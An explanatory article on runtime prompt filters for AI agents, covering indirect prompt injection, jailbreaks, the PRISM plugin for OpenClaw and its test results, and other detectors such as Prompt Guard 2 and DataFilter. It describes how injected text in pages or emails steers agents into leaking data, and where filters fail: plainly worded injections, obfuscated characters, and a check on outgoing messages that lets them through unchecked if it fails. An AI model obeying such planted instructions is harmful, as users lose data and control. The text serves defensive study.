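# Runtime prompt filters for AI agents, and their limits against adaptive and multi-turn attacks

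## What prompt injections and jailbreaks are, and where a filter sits

A runtime prompt filter is software that reads the text going into or out of an AI system while it runs, and blocks, cleans or flags whatever looks like an attack. It sits outside the language model, so developers can add one to a finished product without retraining the model (post hoc deployment). Chatbots can use these filters, though a successful attack on a chatbot produces bad text. The filters are needed more for LLM agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as a browser, a shell or an email account, as well as answering in text. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that an attacker who tricks an agent can cause real-world actions.

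### The agent loop

An agent is a language model wrapped in a program that calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt. The model reads the prompt and either requests a tool, for instance to run a command, or writes a final answer to the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the user sends another message, the program sends the model the whole history along with it.

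A web page that the agent opens becomes part of the prompt. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's page as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it picks its next action based on all of it. Labels in the text mark where each part came from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an ordinary program has separate channels for different inputs, whereas an agent keeps everything in one memory with textual separators. They class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, but both kinds of text influence what the agent does next.

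The labels are weak protection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model can't provide that guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixable in the way SQL injection was.

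*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests this with activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal numerical states, rather than its text, to measure who the model takes to be speaking. The probes mostly identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation is what one would expect if models go by how text sounds more than by where it came from.

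### Who is attacking whom

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. When the term was coined in 2022, people mostly pictured the attacker typing into the system directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker never accesses the system, but plants text in content it is likely to retrieve later. The demonstrations included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text hidden from the user on that page changed what the model did.

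Prompt injections can occur in everyday tasks. David C describes a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model that scores CVs for a recruiter to approve it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) includes examples of an apartment listing that gets an agent to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria, and an incoming email that leads an agent to send the user's bank statements to the attacker.

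A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its developer has ruled out. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which the software developer Willison (2024) was already objecting to in March 2024. Official usage doesn't settle the matter, since NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the attacker's objective, with jailbreaks aiming at prohibited content and direct injections aiming to override the system's instructions. That distinction is slight, since the user may be the attacker in both cases.

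*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two attacks more cleanly, by who works against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Jailbreaks usually aim to produce content that would be dangerous if made public, whereas injections harm particular people through leaked data, deleted files or emails that nobody authorised.

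A jailbreak generally aims at something obviously harmful, so a classifier trained to recognise harmful subjects has something to detect. An indirect injection may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, which is an attack only because the request didn't come from the user. This difference probably helps explain why *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 19 models through 41,824 attacked agent tasks, found that classifiers designed for chat safety transferred poorly to attack text embedded in an agent's surroundings.

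Jailbreaks also differ in how many messages they take. A single-turn jailbreak uses one message. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-turn jailbreak as one that advances a harmful aim over several messages so that no single message exposes the full objective. NIST credits an attack called Crescendo with introducing the idea of an adaptive conversation that includes benign-looking prompts.

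Li and colleagues formalize the attacker's advantage. The attacker has a budget of N turns. After each turn t, a judge assigns a score, s_t, for how fully the model's output meets the harmful goal, and the attack succeeds if s_t reaches a set threshold at any t ≤ N. The attacker therefore needs to succeed only once, and can read each reply before writing the next message. What a defence can detect depends on whether it reads one turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions.

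A "turn" here means a user message and everything the agent does in response, which can be a lot. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may also store injected text in memory, where it can affect the agent's decisions in later turns.

### Where a filter can read

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and a stranger has hidden instructions in that page. The text passes four points, which are also the four at which Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lets customers attach checks to an agent:

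1. The user message. It holds a request and a web address, both harmless, so a filter here has nothing to find. A jailbreak would enter at this point.
2. The tool call. The model asks to fetch the page, and a filter can inspect the address before the program goes there.
3. The fetched content. The page comes back with the hidden instructions in it. This is the last chance to catch them before the model reads them.
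4. The outgoing message. A filter can look for leaked passwords or prohibited content in the summary. If the hidden text has merely slanted the summary, though, the result may look like any other summary.

The agent runs in a loop, so it reaches the second point again. A model that has followed the hidden instructions may now request a different tool, such as one that sends an email. That email could look normal on its own. It looks wrong only when compared with the original request, which was for a summary, and a filter that reads the tool call without the request cannot make that comparison.

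A given product may not use all four points. In one example from Microsoft's documentation, a filter checks an agent's user messages and final answers for violent content, but not its tool calls or tool results. The agent's settings also entirely replace those of the underlying model, so a developer who configured the model carefully can still end up with an unguarded agent. Microsoft has separate checks for attacks in user prompts and for indirect attacks.

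Other designs divide the loop more finely. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a standard for attaching policies to agents, has eight interception points, including one before and one after every model call. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) presents a security layer with ten interception points.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Wherever it sits, a filter is a function s that takes a text x and returns a number, say between 0 and 1, that is higher for texts that look more like attacks. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold τ, and the filter flags x whenever s(x) ≥ τ. The system can then block the text, strip out the suspicious part, warn the model or just record the event. The number may come from a list of suspicious phrases, a small trained classifier, or an LLM judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether the text is an attack. Fraunhofer IIS's *General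 defences for LLM-based Agents* notes that keyword lists often flag harmless text, and that a large guard model is expensive to run and uses a lot of energy.

Lowering τ catches more attacks and also flags more innocent text. Two measures capture this:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

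The attack success rate measures the whole system, since an attack can fail either because the filter stops it or because the model doesn't comply with it. If the filter stops a share d of attacks, and the model complies with a share p of those that get past, the attack success rate is (1 − d) × p. For example, if a filter stops 80% of attacks and the model complies with half of the rest, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. A worse filter in front of a more resistant model could produce the same rate, so we can learn little about the filter from it unless we also know the same model's rate without the filter.

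A false positive rate that would be tolerable in a chatbot, where the filter might check two texts per exchange, can make an agent unusable because an agent reads much more text. If a filter with a 1% false positive rate checks 100 pieces of text during a harmless task, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, false alarms would still interrupt nearly one such task in ten.

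### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Both measures depend on the texts used in the test, and the choice of attacks affects them greatly. A static test set is a fixed collection of known attacks, written without regard to the defence under test. It is easy to reuse and lets researchers compare filters on equal terms. Nasr and colleagues describe reusing such sets as common practice.

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr and colleagues add that the attacker should have ample computing power, following the convention in security research that a defence has to hold against somebody who knows how it works. The attacker may see the model's internals, only its final output, or something in between. Running a stock attack program against a new filter isn't adaptive by this definition, even if the program searches for attacks automatically, because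 nobody has tailored it to the filter.

Static tests mostly measure whether a filter recognises known attacks. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. The attack success rate from a static test is therefore best read as a minimum for a determined attacker. It may still be a fair guide to attackers who reuse old attacks unchanged, and many real attackers may do so.

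### Filters among the other defences

A filter checks text as it passes through, without changing the model or its tools. Retraining changes how the model responds to planted instructions, while tool restrictions limit the damage an agent can do if it follows those instructions.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on filters. Some think a filter that takes little compute is a worthwhile layer of defense because it stops common attacks, even if it misses clever ones. Others assume that some malicious text will always get through, so they think safety should come from limiting what the agent can do. Still others think filters can be made much stronger, for instance by judging the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, or by reading the model's internal states.

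## How PRISM works and how it performed in its own tests

PRISM protects agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works on the user's own devices and communicates through messaging apps. OpenClaw agents can browse the web and run shell commands. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, and its repository had about 388,000 stars by late August 2026.

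Li published PRISM in March 2026. Li's contribution is to apply existing detection methods throughout the agent loop, because an attack can arrive long after the user's first message has passed inspection. The similarly named *PrISM* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis by Myles Anderson, describes a different system, which tracks how untrusted information flows between an agent and its tools.

### Attaching to OpenClaw from outside

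OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives messages, builds prompts, runs tools and sends replies. At certain points, called hooks, it also runs third-party code. The main part of PRISM is a plugin of about 980 lines that uses ten hooks, so the operator (whoever runs the gateway) doesn't have to modify OpenClaw's own code and rework those changes for every new release.

Four optional programs can run next to the gateway:

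- The scanner contains the LLM judge.
- The policy proxy checks tool requests against fixed rules.
- The dashboard shows the operator what PRISM has done and lets the operator change the rules.
- The file monitor watches selected files for tampering.

An operator can start with the plugin alone and add the others later.

Changes to OpenClaw can break PRISM's protections, because PRISM depends on hooks that OpenClaw's developers control. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* still listed subagent_spawning, a hook that ran when an agent was about to start a sub-agent, a second agent that takes over part of the task. The developers removed it in August, according to OpenClaw's *Removed surfaces and replacements*, and its replacement only observes sub-agents that have already started. PRISM's block on sub-agents probably relied on the old hook. A plugin could probably get the same effect by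 blocking the tool that starts sub-agents, but somebody would have to rewrite the plugin. Until then the block would not work, since OpenClaw logs a warning when a plugin uses a removed hook name and never runs the plugin's code for that hook.

The current version of OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* also requires outside plugins to have explicit permission to use before_prompt_build, the hook PRISM uses to warn the model. If PRISM doesn't have that permission, an operator who upgrades OpenClaw would lose the warnings.

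### One request, ten hooks

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to summarise a web page in which a stranger has hidden instructions. Li divides the ten hooks into five phases, and this request passes through most of them.

In the ingress phase, the user's message arrives and triggers message_received. PRISM scans the message and can record that the conversation looks risky, but it can't block anything yet because OpenClaw only lets plugins observe at this hook. PRISM checks the text again at before_prompt_build, while the gateway assembles the prompt. If enough risk has built up, PRISM adds a notice at the start of the prompt telling the model not to obey instructions found in fetched content or tool results. The user's request is harmless, so neither hook has any effect here.

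The pre-execution phase has one hook, before_tool_call, which is the most powerful of the ten. When the model calls a tool to fetch the page, PRISM can check the address and block the call. It can also block commands and file operations that break its rules.

The post-execution phase starts when the page comes back with the hidden instructions in it. At after_tool_call, PRISM applies quick rules to the page and, if the text looks suspicious, sends it to the scanner for a more thorough check. At tool_result_persist, PRISM removes suspicious text before the gateway saves the result. Li aims to make malicious text less likely to reach later prompts.

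OpenClaw limits what these two hooks can do. Its *Hook reference* classes after_tool_call as observation only, so the judge's verdict can raise the session's risk but can't change the page. OpenClaw may not wait for an observing hook to finish, in which case a slow verdict could arrive after the agent has taken its next step. The other hook, tool_result_persist, can change the page, but OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* explains that it is synchronous and that the gateway ignores any answer that isn't ready immediately. A language model takes seconds to answer, so PRISM probably removes text using the quick rules alone.

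If the model follows the hidden instructions and asks to send an email, PRISM can still block the call at before_tool_call. If the page has raised the session's risk far enough, PRISM blocks high-risk tools even when the email looks normal. It only has a record that something earlier in the session looked suspicious, and doesn't compare the email with the user's original request for a summary.

The outbound phase covers what leaves the agent. At before_message_write, PRISM checks text one last time before the gateway saves or shows it. At message_sending, it searches the reply for passwords and other secrets, and can hold back the message if the conversation has become too risky.

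The last three hooks block new sub-agents in high-risk sessions, clear a session's risk when the session ends, and restore saved risk when the gateway restarts.

A check can also crash or take too long, and what happens then depends on the hook. As of late 2026, OpenClaw blocks a tool call if the plugin's check fails or takes more than 15 seconds. But if the check on an outgoing message fails, OpenClaw logs the failure and carries on, so the message can go out unchecked, which makes the outbound check a rather weak last line of defence.

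### The two-tier scan

The first tier of PRISM's scan is a set of weighted rules. PRISM cleans up the text before applying them, because attackers can disguise a phrase so that a simple search misses it but the model can still read it. It converts unusual Unicode characters into standard ones, decodes some of the percent codes used in web addresses, and removes zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen.

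The rules then look for typical signs of an attack, such as language that tries to override the model's instructions or give it a new role, requests for the hidden system prompt or for credentials, and dangerous commands. If c(x) is the tidied text, r_i(c(x)) is 1 when rule i matches and 0 when it doesn't, and w_i is the weight of rule i, the score is roughly

s(x) = Σ w_i · r_i(c(x)) + b(x),

where b(x) stands for extra points, for instance when the tidying has uncovered something suspicious. PRISM uses this score at several hooks because it takes so little time to compute.

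The second tier is the LLM judge, which reads only some tool results. What happens to a tool result depends on its score:

1. If the score is low, the plugin treats the text as harmless and the judge never sees it.
2. If the score is higher, the plugin sends the text to the scanner, which asks the judge. The scanner combines the judge's opinion with the rule score and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious.
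3. If the score is very high, the scanner declares the text malicious without asking the judge.

This arrangement is a cascade, in which a fast check screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a slower one. It saves a lot of time, but the judge can't correct the rules' mistakes on text they score very low or very high. An injection that makes an ordinary request in plain language may score too low to reach the judge. A security article that quotes attacks may score so high that the scanner flags it as malicious without the judge's review. Li's tests found the second kind of mistake, while the first follows from the design.

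PRISM can also run without the judge. If the judge doesn't respond in time, the scanner falls back on the rule score. If the scanner doesn't respond, the plugin adds a limited amount of risk to the session instead of blocking immediately.

### The session risk score

Many signals are too weak to justify blocking anything on their own. PRISM therefore keeps a session risk score, a running total of suspicious signals over a conversation or agent session. Call the current total R. PRISM's responses get stricter as R passes three thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃:

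- At τ₁, PRISM adds the warning to the prompt.
- At τ₂, it blocks high-risk tools.
- At τ₃, it also stops the agent from starting sub-agents.

A single false alarm might therefore only add an unnecessary warning to the prompt, but several can take away tools the agent needs for a legitimate task.

PRISM keeps separate totals for conversations and sessions. Incoming and outgoing messages count towards the conversation, while prompts and tool results count towards the session. Li separated them so that a suspicious message in one session doesn't restrict an unrelated session on the same messaging channel. The separation relies on the gateway labelling each session correctly.

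Each risk entry has an expiry time, and PRISM regularly deletes expired entries. Otherwise, an agent that runs for weeks would lose access to its tools as false alarms accumulated. Setting the expiry time involves a trade-off because, as Li acknowledges, PRISM's ability to catch a gradual attack depends on how long it keeps entries and how slowly the attacker proceeds.

### Rules on actions

Many of PRISM's checks don't involve judging whether a text looks like an attack. They apply to what the agent is trying to do:

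- **Commands.** PRISM compares the requested program with lists of allowed and forbidden ones. It also rejects special characters and command forms that would let a permitted program launch arbitrary code.
- **File paths.** PRISM converts the requested path to a standard form and compares it with a list of protected locations. The comparison covers only the text of the path and doesn't follow symbolic links (entries that point to another file), so Li doesn't present it as a complete sandbox.
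- **Network destinations.** PRISM refuses connections to private networks and sorts other domains into tiers, which it treats differently.
- **Secrets.** PRISM searches outgoing messages for patterns that match known types of credentials. It will miss a secret in an unfamiliar format.

The policy proxy adds another set of rules if the operator routes tool requests through it. It checks the caller's access token, whether the session belongs to that caller, and whether the rules permit the requested tool. It also has its own guard against dangerous commands.

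An attacker can't get a forbidden tool past these rules by rewording a web page, because the rules don't depend on its wording. But the rules are only as good as the operator's lists, and Li notes that operators have to keep reviewing them as their needs change.

PRISM also logs its decisions. Each log entry is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so the operator can detect later edits by verifying the log. The log helps operators investigate an attack afterwards but doesn't prevent one.

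### What the tests covered

Li wrote 110 test cases by hand. An unprotected configuration that lets everything through got 50 of them right, so 50 cases are harmless and 60 are attacks. They fall into three groups according to which part of PRISM handles them:

- 30 cases are single texts for the scan. They include three direct and three indirect injections.
- 33 cases are tool requests for the policy proxy, of which 18 are abusive and 15 are legitimate.
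- 47 cases are sequences of steps that run through the plugin's real hooks. Li calls these lifecycle cases.

The tests did not include a complete gateway or an agent that could comply with an attack, so they measured how often PRISM blocks attacks. They did not measure the attack success rate, which also depends on how often the model complies with attacks that PRISM fails to block.

Li also built each group of cases to test a particular part of PRISM. That is a sensible way to check that the parts work, but it makes the cases more like component tests than a sample of real attacks.

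### Reading text without a judge

On the 30 single texts, with no judge model available, the scan got 15 right, which is what random guessing would average. Li reports a precision of 0.526 (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) and a recall of 0.625 (the share of attacks that PRISM flags). This implies that PRISM caught 10 of 16 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 14 harmless texts. Several of the harmless texts were deliberately difficult, with security vocabulary or quoted attacks, so the false positive rate should be lower in everyday use, but weighted rules are evidently bad at distinguishing attacks from texts about attacks.

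Li then repeated the test with a scripted judge, whose verdicts were written into the test cases in advance. The score rose to 26 of 30, and the scan caught every attack. This confirms that PRISM uses the judge's verdicts properly. It doesn't measure how well a real model would judge these texts, and Li doesn't claim that it does.

Even a judge with scripted answers couldn't fix the four remaining errors, because the scanner never sent those texts to the judge. All four were harmless, but their rule scores were high enough for the scanner to label them malicious without the judge. Only eight of the 30 texts were labeled this way, so apparently half of those eight were harmless. Sending high-scoring texts to the judge as well would probably remove some of these errors, but it would require more slow calls.

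### The comparison of five configurations

Li's most realistic test used only the 47 lifecycle cases and the 33 tool requests, 80 cases in total. The judge this time was a real model, qwen3:8b, which is small, open and was running locally. Li ran five configurations on the same cases. "Rules alone" means the weighted text rules without the plugin's hooks, and "full PRISM" adds the policy proxy to the plugin and scanner.

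| Configuration | Attack block rate | False positive rate | Attacks blocked, of 44 | Harmless cases flagged, of 36 | Delay at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 ms |
| Rules alone | 0.409 | 0.222 | 18 | 8 | 0.046 ms |
| Plugin only | 0.455 | 0.194 | 20 | 7 | 0.583 ms |
| Plugin and scanner | 0.545 | 0.139 | 24 | 5 | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM | 0.955 | 0.139 | 42 | 5 | 15.8 s |

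The counts in the table follow from Li's published rates. The unprotected configuration got 36 of the 80 cases right, so 36 cases are harmless and 44 are attacks. Multiplying 44 by the block rates gives 18, 20, 24 and 42 blocked attacks, and multiplying 36 by the false positive rates gives 8, 7, 5 and 5 false alarms.

Among the four protected configurations, adding the policy proxy produces by far the largest gain, raising the number of blocked attacks from 24 to 42. The increase of 18 equals the number of abusive tool requests in the slice. Li doesn't break the result down this way, but the other figures are consistent with the whole gain coming from those requests. The system scored 40 of 47 on the lifecycle cases both with and without the proxy, and the proxy alone got all 33 tool requests right, which adds up to full PRISM's total of 73. Without the proxy, the system would let all 33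 tool requests through and get only the 15 legitimate ones right. Adding those 15 to the 40 lifecycle cases gives 55, which matches Li's total.

The last jump therefore almost certainly came from rules on actions, not from better reading of text. Its size depends on how Li composed the test. The configurations without the proxy lacked the part of PRISM that those 18 cases were meant to test, so the jump would have been bigger if the slice had contained twice as many abusive tool requests, and there would have been no jump if it had contained none.

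If the plugin and scanner missed all 18 abusive tool requests, they blocked 24 of the other 26 attacks, or 92%, compared with 54.5% of attacks overall. Their five false alarms must all have come from the 21 harmless lifecycle cases, which makes the false alarm rate on those cases 24%, compared with 13.9% overall. The 24 blocked attacks can't all be credited to reading text, because the plugin also has its own rules on commands, files and destinations.

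### How much the judge added

Adding the scanner to the plugin raised the number of correct lifecycle cases from 34 to 40, and most of that improvement occurred without a language model. When Li ran the scanner with no model behind it, the score was 38. It was 40 with the real language model as judge and 41 with a scripted judge.

Part of the explanation is that, in the plugin-only configuration, every suspicious tool result leads to a failed call to the scanner, and each failure adds risk to the session. Li found that this extra risk caused PRISM to block some harmless cases in which training material quoted an attack. A scanner that responds avoids this added risk, even if it uses only the rules.

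The real model thus contributed a net gain of two cases out of 47. Li sees the live run as confirmation that the scanner's benefit is observable with a real model, but two cases are weak evidence that an LLM judge adds value. A stronger model might do better, but the scripted judge gained only three cases over the scanner with no model, so the judge's room for improvement seems small, at least on these cases.

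### Delays

The rules had a 95th-percentile delay of 0.046 milliseconds, meaning that only one case in twenty took longer, and the whole plugin had one of about half a millisecond. The delay rose to 12.5 seconds with the scanner and 15.8 seconds with full PRISM. Li attributes nearly all of this to waiting for the local model. The three extra seconds for full PRISM are probably also due to variation in the model's response time, since looking up a fixed rule is fast.

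Most cases never reached the judge, so the cascade kept the typical delay tiny. The median was 0.18 milliseconds with the scanner and 1.8 milliseconds with full PRISM. A user would notice the delay when a case reached the judge, particularly in a long task that produces several suspicious tool results.

At the 99th percentile the delay was about 20 seconds, which is also the time limit Li set for the model. The slowest calls probably reached that limit and fell back on the rules. Li had also extended the plugin's own waiting time to 21 seconds so that it wouldn't treat a slow answer as a failure. A shorter limit would give quicker responses but fewer verdicts from the model, though faster hardware would ease this trade-off. The measurements come from the test program, and Li warns against treating them as the delays of a deployed system.

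### Limits of the evidence

Li describes the results as preliminary and the set of cases as a small pilot. It has too few cases to estimate the error rates precisely. Even if the 36 harmless cases were a random sample of ordinary use, five false alarms would be compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 6% to 29%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

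The tests also don't isolate the effect of the session risk score. Li proposes switching it off and judging each message independently, but the published results don't include that experiment. Some lifecycle cases become blockable only after a scanner verdict raises the risk, which suggests that the score is useful, but how much it adds is unknown. Li also has no data yet from large deployments or long periods of operation.

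All the test cases were fixed in advance, and no adaptive attacker studied PRISM's rules or responses to get around them. Li expects that adaptive or novel attacks may evade both the rules and the judge, and claims only that PRISM makes a successful attack harder. The block rate of 0.955 was measured on 44 known attacks, and a fixed list of permissions was enough to stop 18 of them.

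## The case for filters: cheap to add, useful against common attacks

People who build filters start from the situation of many developers, who already have an agent, run it on someone else's model, and will face at least some attacks that reuse familiar wording. A filter can stop many of those attacks now, for little money. Its builders don't usually claim that it makes an agent safe. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's technical description of a free filter, lists adaptive attackers among the filter's limitations and presents the filter as an additional layer of defence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its filter as practical for the short and medium term, and models that resist injection by themselves as a longer-term prospect.

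### Pattern rules

A pattern rule looks for particular words or characters. Developers usually write these rules as regular expressions, search patterns that can match several spellings or word orders at once. The rules run almost instantly on an ordinary processor (PRISM's took well under a millisecond), and an operator can see which rule matched.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules of an open-source filter, prompt-shield, with its other detectors switched off. The test was static and used 8,276 attacks from three public collections, none of which Munirathinam had used to write the rules. The rules caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without such wording. On another public collection, the same rules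 caught almost nothing. Rules are therefore a reasonable defence against copied attacks but a poor one against injections that read like ordinary requests.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following handwritten rules, and it doesn't have to be a neural network. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, trained one on word counts, giving more weight to words that are frequent in a text but rare elsewhere. It classified 93.4% of more than 2,000 held-out prompts correctly, blocking 96.5% of the attacks but also about 13% of the harmless prompts. The test was static, and its prompts came from the same collections as the training data, which made them easier to classify.

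Most current detectors are small transformers, the same general type of network as a language model, but with a label as output instead of text. The network reads a passage and produces two numbers, z₁ for "attack" and z₀ for "harmless", which the filter converts into a score:

s(x) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

Because the network reads words in context, it can recognise some paraphrases that a fixed pattern would miss.

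Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two versions, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), not counting those that represent the vocabulary. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) puts the larger version at 278.8 million in total, still far smaller than the models it protects. The smaller version is mainly for English.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for embedded instructions more generally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. Injections that reach an agent phrased as ordinary requests therefore fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect.

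Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are about the same size as the larger Prompt Guard model. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced PIGuard under the name InjecGuard, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented it under its current name.

A detector's published accuracy can change drastically with the test. ProtectAI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* gives a recall of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data. Li and Liu ran the same detector on attacks from two other collections, and it caught 48.6%. Both tests were static, so the gap doesn't come from attackers adapting to the detector.

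### LLM judges and explicit rules

An LLM judge receives the text and a description of what counts as an attack. It can take the user's task into account and explain its verdict, but writing an answer takes much longer than producing a single score. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took 7.9 seconds per text, about 500 times as long as PIGuard's 15 milliseconds, and caught only slightly more attacks (79.1% compared with 77.4%). Newer models may well have widened the gap in accuracy.

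Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, try to make the judge's job easier by giving it less text and an explicit standard. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A language model with 8 billion parameters processes the user's task, the text the agent has collected and the proposed action. The program measures attention, a set of internal weights that indicate how much each piece of the text influenced the model's processing of the action.
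3. The program finds the three short stretches with the highest average attention and keeps some text around each. By default this leaves at most 630 tokens, however much the agent has read.
4. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, reads those passages along with the task, the action and a list of written rules. It explains its reasoning and decides whether the passages contain an injection.

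Under one rule, instructions necessary for the user's task don't count as an injection. An operator can add others, such as a rule that instructions in an email from Alice are harmless if the user asked the agent to read it. That rule would be risky if an attacker had taken over Alice's account. AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check, so its developers recommend running it only before risky actions, such as shell commands.

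### Cleaners

A cleaner removes the suspect part of a text and passes on the rest, so the agent can often finish its task. DataFilter, for example, is an 8-billion-parameter language model that takes the user's instruction and the fetched text and reproduces the text without the injected instructions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues first tried a version that didn't see the user's instruction. It stopped every attack in their agent test, but only by deleting anything phrased as a command, and many commands are harmless, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. With the user's instruction as context, the model has a better chance of telling which commands belong.

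DataFilter was trained on about 19,000 pairs of instructions and data from a public dataset, with an unrelated instruction inserted into the data. The correct output was the data without the insertion. The training set also included unaltered examples, so that the model would learn to copy harmless text unchanged. Early versions sometimes deleted the inserted instruction and then made up a continuation, so the training set also included texts that stop abruptly, for which the correct output stops at the same point.

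The benefit shows up in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 tasks with simulated tools while injections arrive in the tool results. Under one of the strongest standard attacks, an agent using GPT-4o completed 45.8% of its tasks without a defence, 38.7% with Prompt Guard 2 and 72.4% with DataFilter. Prompt Guard 2 lowered the figure because it stopped some tasks. But if a cleaner such as DataFilter deletes a harmless sentence, the agent may carry on without it and nobody will notice.

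Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) give a reason to interpret such results cautiously. Their much simpler cleaner reached the lowest possible attack success rate on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and they concluded that the attacks in these benchmarks are weak.

### Size, delay and accuracy

The results below all come from static test sets. The attacks and hardware differ between tests, so the table isn't a ranking of the filters. Adaptive attackers do much better against several of them.

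| Filter | Parameters | Delay per check | Published result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 22 million | 19.3 ms | Catches 88.7% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate | Meta |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 86 million | 92.4 ms | Catches 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate | Meta |
| Protect AI | About 86 million | 15.8 ms | Catches 48.6% of attacks, flags 13.8% of harmless texts | Li and Liu |
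| PIGuard | About 86 million | 15.3 ms | Catches 77.4% of attacks, flags 14.3% of harmless texts | Li and Liu |
| GPT-4o as judge | Not public | 7.9 s | Catches 79.1% of attacks, flags 9.2% of harmless texts | Li and Liu |
| AgentWatcher | 8 billion and 4 billion | 8.2 s | Cuts attack success on AgentDojo from 22% to at most 1% | Wang, Zou and colleagues |
| DataFilter | 8 billion | Under 0.6 s per task (estimate) | Cuts attack success on AgentDojo from as much as 42.5% to at most 1.2% | Wang, Chen and colleagues |

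The delay a filter adds depends heavily on the set-up. Meta lists 92.4 milliseconds for the first Prompt Guard, while Li and Liu measured 15.3 milliseconds, perhaps on shorter texts.

### Why adding a filter costs so little

A company whose customer service agent calls a commercial model over the internet doesn't have the model's weights (its trained parameters), so it can't retrain the model to resist injections. The provider could, but Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that such training must not make the model worse at ordinary work, and that providers compete on how well their models do that work.

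A filter needs only the text, all of which already passes through the company's own program. When a tool returns a result, the program can send it to the filter before adding it to the prompt. The model and the tools don't have to change.

Training a filter is a small job. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained DataFilter in 300 steps on two graphics processors (GPUs), and Li and Liu trained PIGuard on about 77,000 texts. Both teams released their filters, so the company doesn't have to train its own.

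A company can keep the same filter when it changes models. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested the filter AgentWatcher with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the attack success rate fell to 1% or less with every model. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed dropped by at most four percentage points.

Developers can also change a filter quickly, without changing the model. When a new attack starts circulating, a developer can add a pattern for it or edit the judge's instructions, then test the change on saved traffic. If the filter causes trouble, the company can raise the threshold, set the filter to record suspicious text instead of blocking it, or switch it off.

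The smaller filters cost little to run. Groq, a company that hosts models, charges $0.04 per million tokens for the larger Prompt Guard 2, so checking a million texts of 500 tokens each would cost about $20. Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds 1% to the cost of an AgentDojo task with GPT-4o and 17.5% to the time it takes.

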